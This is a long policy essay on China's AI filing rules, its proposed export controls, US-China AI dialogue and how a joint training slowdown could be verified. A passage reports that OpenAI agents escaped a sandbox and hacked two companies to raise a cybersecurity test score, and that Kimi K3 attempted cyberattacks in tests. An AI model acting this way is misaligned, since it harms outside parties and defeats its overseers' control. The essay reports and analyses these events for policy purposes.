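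A technical standard, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, describes the tests the company should run itself. The February 2024 version set minimums of 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

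A safety licence might require a pass rate well above 90%. Thirty acceptable answers in a row are enough for 95% confidence that a model fails less than 10% of the time, whereas Heron, the invented model from earlier, needed about 3,000 to meet its limit. The lower standard makes some sense for political content. Singer and Sheehan note that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a stray answer about Tiananmen threatens the party much less than a post that millions of people share. A single correct answer about how to make a pathogen could do far more damage.

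The time this takes varies widely. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Hogue-Spears uses cases like this to argue that published requirements help prepared companies move faster. But Baidu had offered an invitation-only version since March, so the public waited more than five months for access, partly because the rules were not ready. Other companies may spend a long time repeatedly testing and fine-tuning their models. Bit Wise suggests that some could launch abroad first while they wait for a result in China.

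CAC has had trouble keeping up as well. One lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was considering giving only riskier models the full examination. That August, its head promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. Approvals have since become much more frequent, though more applications or easier tests could also explain the increase.

### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise quotes two scholars of Chinese AI policy who disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that, according to lawyers, many companies are "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that officials treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

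The text of the rules supports Zhang. Article 17 uses the terms of the older algorithm filing, which companies completed after launch and which lawyers describe as largely a formality. But in practice CAC added a second, much harder procedure without writing it into the regulation. One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law might follow.

No company can formally fail this second procedure. A company that does not pass changes its model and tries again, and CAC publishes only the successes. This makes it hard to measure how strict the officials are. The Chinese outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

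Sheehan's reading seems closer to the truth for public chatbots, because a company cannot lawfully launch one until CAC accepts its application. If officials never accept it, the effect is the same as a refusal, except that the company has no decision to appeal. China therefore has something close to de facto licensing for consumer services. Zhang's description better fits the lighter procedures, which cover a great many products.

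On either reading, the system is not a licence for frontier models in general, because it does not cover training or internal use. An American licence that covered only general release would not cover them either.

### How far have frontier risks entered the rules?

The 31 risks in the 2024 standard range from subversion and discrimination to leaked trade secrets, but cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control are not listed separately. Singer and Sheehan report a similar emphasis in CAC's own audits, in which its specialised teams concentrated on how reliably models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

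China addresses the other dangers mainly through guidance. CAC oversaw the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the two. Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI might help people learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or might itself develop self-awareness beyond human control. Version 2.0 added more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users, including ways to restore an earlier version of a model. It also recommends kill switches and third-party checks, and grades AI systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them.

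Framework 2.0 is a technical document from a standards committee, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The safety commitments that 16 Chinese companies made around the beginning of 2025 are not legally binding either. They closely resemble promises that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. In 2025 China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law.

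Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to build on the filing system when a Chinese laboratory produces a model like Mythos. CAC could require companies to disclose advanced cyber abilities, file again after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept limits on who may use it. That would need new technical standards but no new legal theory. The prediction is plausible, since regulators already have accounts on unreleased models and routinely ask for changes. But testing whether a model can break into a network takes much more skill than asking it about Taiwan, and the filing figures don't show whether CAC has people with that skill.

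Recent models show little sign of having been screened for such abilities during the filing process. Kimi K3 came out nearly three years after the Measures took effect, yet it still attempted the cyberattacks in the British and American tests with its safeguards on. Officials either did not check for this or did not consider it a reason to hold the model back.

### The export proposal of October 2026

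China's first binding rules to address advanced models as a security problem are about exports. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

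*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposed restrictions, based on a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A large model would be restricted if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would be restricted whatever its size, and one trained on "core data" could not leave the country. Agents above a certain level of performance would need a licence, and exporting agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be illegal.

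*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that at least two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test would also catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But it needs an agreed ranking, and the best-known indexes rank the leading models differently. A Chinese model could also drop out of the top ten simply because American companies had released better ones.

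Whether the technology itself leaves China matters most. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the commerce ministry's answers for the main ways Chinese companies sell AI abroad.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
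| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Publishes the model as open source | Automatic licence, with approval almost as soon as the company reports the release |
| Installs the model on servers abroad in other cases | Ordinary export licence |

China's proposal distinguishes online use of a model from a transfer of its weights. The American order against Anthropic in June did not, since it covered online use. China's approach fits the technology better, because only a transfer of the weights is irreversible. But the proposal restricts open release least. It would exempt technology that is already public, so the controls would no longer apply to a model once its developer had published it.

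Commercial interest probably explains this. Hogue-Spears calls open weights China's most successful way of distributing its AI worldwide, and Chinese companies have won many foreign users with cheap models that anyone can download and adapt. China would lose that advantage if it placed a real restriction on open release. The ministry's stated reasons include keeping AI under human control, but the list also covers chip designs and solar panels. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts on preventing core technologies from flowing abroad.

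Cybersecurity is the clearest exception. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Chinese officials are worried about the same abilities that alarmed U.S. officials in the spring. But a general-purpose model that can write malware does not clearly belong in either category, and an export rule would not limit its use inside China. The list also includes five biomedical technologies, some involving pathogens, but those entries cover laboratory methods, not what an AI model might teach someone.

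A rule that took effect on 16 October, before the list was final, requires companies to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, describes a registration form whose main items are the exporter, the technology, the recipient, the purpose and the price. Safety test results are not among them.

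Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The registration is much closer to paperwork than to a safety review, and if the announcement is accurate, it took less than a week, which is shorter than any review that American legislators have proposed.

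An American refusal to license a dangerous model would gain more time if China held back its own equivalent, and Beijing now has a procedure it could use to do that. It chose to make approval automatic, at least for now, but it will learn about each registered release in advance and could end automatic approval if a model alarmed officials. Foreign companies that build on Chinese open models already have to consider that possibility.

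### Progress under a filter

Chinese laboratories have improved quickly under these rules. DeepSeek released R1 a year and a half after CAC issued the Measures, and by 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind the best American ones.

China's experience weakens the claim that any review before release would be ruinous. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, reports that Daniel Castro warned in May that such oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". China's procedure has many of the faults that critics of licensing fear. Its rules are vague, its rounds of testing have no fixed limit, and officials can hold up a product without ever refusing it. Chinese companies still narrowed the gap with their American competitors, despite having far fewer chips.

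Chinese laboratories might have narrowed the gap faster without the filing, but nobody can test this. They also had other help, including what they learned by copying American models and a protected home market. China keeps most Western AI services out, so a Chinese company waiting for CAC's acceptance loses few customers to foreign competitors. An American developer waiting for a licence would lack that protection, because its customers could download a Chinese model in the meantime.

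The filing also delays only release, so the delays do not add up across generations of models. China's experience is reasonable evidence about a short review before public release, but not about the waits between generations that Amodei proposes, because China has imposed nothing similar.

A strict safety licence would differ most in what happens after a model fails a test. When a Chinese model gives the wrong answer about Taiwan, its developer can block some keywords, fine-tune the model and submit it again, without making it worse at writing software. A model that can break into a well-defended network is harder to correct, because the same skills make it useful to programmers and network defenders. The developer could add filters to a hosted version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but the authority might have to refuse an open release of a finished and valuable model. There is no public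 record of CAC refusing one for that reason.

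## Could the United States and China slow down together?

A licence shortens the American lead only if Chinese developers keep working while American ones wait. If both countries imposed the same wait, neither would gain on the other, and the competition objection would be much weaker. The two governments resumed talks about AI risks in September 2026, but neither has proposed a joint limit, and much of the technology needed to verify compliance with one does not exist yet.

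### What a joint rule would need

The two countries would have to agree on a limit, a way to detect breaches, and what happens after a breach, none of which is simple even in theory.

In the earlier example, the United States is six months ahead and each country needs six months to build a new generation of models. If both agree to wait two and a half months before using a finished model to build the next, they must still decide when the rule takes effect. It could apply to both from the same date, or to each country only once it has a model as good as the best American one on the day they signed.

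| | United States | China, if the rule binds both from the same date | China, if the rule binds from the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American model on the day of signing | Month 0 | Month 8.5 | Month 6 |
| Next generation | Month 8.5 | Month 17 | Month 14.5 |
| The one after | Month 17 | Month 25.5 | Month 23 |

With a common date, China falls from six months behind to eight and a half. With a common level, it stays six months behind but also catches up for two and a half months in every cycle, while the Americans are still building. Both rules could be called equal, but each government would prefer one of them. Negotiators would also need to agree on which models the rule covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected negotiators to look for basic terms of this kind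 in the first talks, such as what counts as a frontier model.

How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on the size of the lead. If one country secretly carries on while the other waits, and inspectors need two months to notice, the cheating country gains at most two months. If the United States started six months ahead, it could withstand a Chinese breach and still lead by four months, whereas an American breach would leave China eight months behind. The country that is already behind therefore has more reason to insist on quick inspections.

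The response to a breach matters because each country will comply only if it expects cheating to fail. The obvious response is for the other country to drop its own waits, but monitoring sometimes produces false alarms. If it does so in 1% of months, there is a 21% chance of at least one false alarm within two years, and an agreement that ended at the first alarm might not last long. A better rule would give inspectors a few days to visit the suspected site, and let the other country drop its waits only if the inspectors confirmed the breach or the host refused them entry.

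### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

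Talks resumed in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

Both governments published the result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) is nearly identical to Xinhua's, except that it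 uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises a meeting "by" November.

Press reports compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. Like a hotline, it is meant to let each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. But neither text defines "incident". As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

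Before the two presidents next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement extends the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons but doesn't limit what either country may train or release.

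Neither president has asked for such a limit. Before the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States would resist attempts to stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi talks more about safety and human control, but at the same meeting he called AI an engine of growth and urged other countries to adopt it more widely. A government can hold both positions without wanting its own laboratories to wait.

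A modest dialogue can still be useful. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue Washington would learn from it about China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials would presumably learn the same about the United States. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* summarises the views of one Chinese scholar who considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps such as exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a common vocabulary. The autumn's results fit that advice fairly well.

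### The employees' letter

Some of the pressure for a joint slowdown comes from people who build the models. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

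That makes the letter easy to sign, and it may also be the right order. A government that wants a joint limit in 2028 has to start building ways to check it well before then. One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

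### Asking for cooperation while tightening the chip controls

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington for two things that China's government found hard to reconcile. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety. He also wanted it to "hold the line" on export controls, by refusing to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them and by stopping smuggling and remote access. Three of his competitors, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's general direction within about nine hours, according to Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

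China's commerce ministry responded two days later, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing AI will need China's cooperation but is openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it stands to gain from the restrictions it recommends.

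Xiang's complaint is serious. If the United States will slow China down whether or not China signs, China gets little in return for signing. It might even lose, because a freeze agreed while the controls are holding it back would keep it in second place. Chinese officials also see American motives much as Americans see theirs. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning.

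The American case for chip controls is that they lengthen the country's lead and so give it time to be cautious at home, which is why Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries talk. Another argument for keeping them is that the United States can use them in bargaining. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and a country rarely gets much for a concession it has already made.

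The controls have not stopped the talks so far. The commerce ministry denounced the essay on 14 September, and the two governments announced their dialogue less than two weeks later. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's remote access to chips, and the meeting still produced the understanding on military decisions. But China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline and a great deal by limiting training, so it could accept a hotline under export controls and still refuse a limit on training.

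One possible bargain connecting the two subjects is for the United States to sell China more chips on condition that they stay in data centres that inspectors can monitor. This would give China more computing power and let the United States know where it was. It is uncertain how much China would concede in return. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy, because China wants to build its own. Moonshot reportedly fears losing its rented Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese laboratories want foreign chips more than their government does.

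### Counting the chips

Any limit on training has to start with the hardware, because outsiders cannot see the algorithms. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. Inspectors would therefore need to be confident that the chip inventory was not missing a group that large.

Counting the chips can start with sales records, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's best AI chips. Chips made in China and smuggled chips are harder to count. Only China has good records of the chips it makes. Smugglers may have moved about 100,000 chips through Malaysia, three times as many as the hidden run would need. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting it bought them illegally, so getting companies to declare them would probably require an American amnesty.

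A trusted server can also help to establish where a chip is by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A delayed reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this type, which customers could choose to install.

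The method exists, but China may not accept it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Under an agreement, Chinese companies would have to accept a feature that their regulator has treated as a security threat.

### Inspecting the data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 32,000 H100 chips draws roughly 45 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to track the largest American sites and estimate their power, and intelligence agencies can surely do better.

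However, a photograph does not show what the computers are doing. A 45-megawatt hall could be training a model, answering customers' questions or storing films. A developer could also split the chips among several ordinary-looking buildings, though training would then be somewhat slower. To learn more, inspectors would have to enter the buildings and count the chips.

Arms control offers a precedent for rival states inspecting each other. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Such arrangements can break down, however. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No AI agreement has included inspections, and they would be harder to carry out because chips are much easier to move than missiles.

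### Checking what a training run did

Once inspectors are inside, they have to check whether the work being done matches what was declared. The best-known design comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of their choosing from one snapshot and see whether the result matched the next one.

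Inspectors would not need to repeat everything in the record. Suppose it has 10,000 stretches and they repeat 100 at random. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, the inspectors have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only 0.1%, their chance is less than 10%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal a large secret project than a small one.

Repeating a calculation is also harder than it seems, because two runs of the same program on AI chips give slightly different results. Researchers have made progress on this problem for finished models. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers with those from a trusted copy that used the same random seed. Within about 300 tokens, they could tell whether a provider had secretly substituted a compressed version. Inspectors could use a test like this to check that a data centre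 which claims to be serving customers really is. Nobody has shown that the full procedure works on a frontier training run.

Two recent changes make the task harder. Developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so much of a training run looks like ordinary use. Algorithms also keep improving. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that needs 32,000 chips today will need about 5,300 in a year and 900 in two. A treaty that limited operations would have to lower its limit every year to hold capability steady, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

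### Protecting secrets

A thorough inspection would reveal much of what a spy would look for. The snapshots in Shavit's design are the model's weights, and the training record contains the methods that the developer most wants to hide. Neither country would let the other's engineers copy the weights or the record.

Nuclear scientists worked on the same problem in the late 1990s, when American, Russian and international experts designed an "information barrier", a sealed device that would measure a warhead and show only a green or a red light. The AI equivalent would be a sealed computer inside the data centre that repeats the sampled work and reports only whether the results match. Both countries would have to trust the device, so each would want to build it or take it apart first. The nuclear version never went into routine use, partly because that trust is hard to get.

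The most detailed survey of the options, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually use these approaches to check each other's large-scale AI work, with enough overlap that a single failure would not defeat the whole system. They also warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

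| Method | What it could show | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where large data centres are and how much power they use | In use |
| Timing signals from chips | That a chip is within a certain distance | Available for some Nvidia chips, if the customer agrees |
| Counting chips on site | Whether a declaration is accurate | Routine in arms control, untried for AI |
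| Repeating samples of the work | Whether a declared task really took place | Works in experiments on models' answers; a design for frontier training |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Whether a run obeyed the rules, without revealing the model | Mostly designs |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites and false records | Governments spy already; no agreed programme |

The human methods could start soonest, but they would expose American breaches more easily than Chinese ones. More than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a public letter, and reporters regularly find out about unreleased American models, so an American breach would probably reach the newspapers. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret project would run a far greater risk, and the United States would therefore have to depend more on its spies.

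### Why releases are easier to check

Checking a release requires none of this machinery. Companies publicize the models they release, and a rival government can use them the same day. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities within a week of its launch. If China and the United States agreed not to release models that could break into a well-defended network, each could check the other's compliance by downloading or querying its models.

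Such an agreement would also suit both governments. Neither gains when criminals get hold of a model that can attack hospitals or banks. The two sides also would not have to reveal anything about their laboratories. China would have to give up something, because its companies win foreign users by releasing open weights, but it could limit that loss by holding back only the few models with dangerous abilities.

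But both countries could obey the agreement while still racing inside their laboratories. Each could use an unreleased model to design the next, or give it to its armed forces. The strongest American models are reportedly unreleased already, and so were some of the models that reached real computer systems during tests in the summer. A rule on releases would largely satisfy people whose main worry is misuse by outsiders, but it would do little for those who worry about losing control of AI or about a rival's secret breakthrough.

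It would be a mistake to fill the gap with a promise that nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Without working verification, a ban on secret training runs would restrain whichever country was more honest or had employees who were more likely to reveal violations.

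### Recognising allies' reviews

Governments that already trust each other could adopt mutual recognition sooner. Under this arrangement, which Rasser recommends for allies, a country accepts another's safety review instead of repeating it. If the United States, the UK and the EU each took 60 days to review a model, one after another, the developer would wait 180 days to reach all three markets, compared with 60 days under mutual recognition. The countries could also divide the work, with the UK building the cyber tests and another country building the biological ones.

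The arrangement is only as good as its least careful member, because developers would seek approval wherever it is easiest. It also depends on trust between regulators, which can be lost quickly. Aviation regulators normally accept each other's judgement of an aircraft, but after the second 737 MAX crash China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and many other countries also acted without waiting for the FAA. This trust is newer in AI, where the June order against Anthropic cut off the UK's AISI in the middle of its evaluation.

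If allies recognised each other's licences, a licence would cost less, but this would not answer the competition objection, because China would not be part of the arrangement. At most, it would create a large market with one set of rules, which Chinese companies might choose to meet to sell there.

### Sharing incident reports

The new channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, American officials would have needed a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in.

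Beijing would also have had to believe them. A government that had ordered an attack would deny it too, so a denial alone proves little. Records of what the agents did would make the denial more convincing, but they might reveal how the model works or how weak the laboratory's security was. Officials will be tempted to report late or leave out the embarrassing parts.

They may also not answer the phone. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exercises and a written list of what each side must report would make silence harder to excuse.

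At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei suggested building up from steps like this. Countries would first agree to limited measures, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which are the easiest part because they need no verification.

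### A licence that follows the lead

The United States could also act alone and address the competition objection in its own law by tying the rules to the size of its lead. A statute might require a wait of 60 days between model generations while China is more than six months behind, 30 days while the gap is between three and six months, and no wait when it is less than three. American developers would be careful while the country's lead was large enough to allow it, and they would know that the rules would not make them lose it.

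Nobody measures the lead well enough. Estimates from 2026 ranged from four months to eight, so an official could have justified a wait of either 60 days or 30. The gap also shrinks with each big Chinese launch and then grows again, so the required wait could jump from 60 days to 30 and back within months. American companies would have a reason to exaggerate every Chinese success. The measurements would also exclude models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

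Averaging several indexes over a year would smooth out the jumps, but the law would then react slowly to a real Chinese breakthrough. A more serious weakness would remain, because the law would still drop its safeguards when the two countries were nearly level, which is when developers have the strongest motive to cut corners. Legislators could reduce this danger by relaxing only the waiting time and keeping the tests and security requirements whatever China does.

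Congress could also use the same clause to lengthen the wait if China adopted an equal one and inspectors could confirm it. China would then have something to gain from restraint, and the United States could pass its own law without waiting for a treaty. For now the President could confirm only what Chinese companies release, so a longer wait before release is the only part of the bargain that either country could safely offer.
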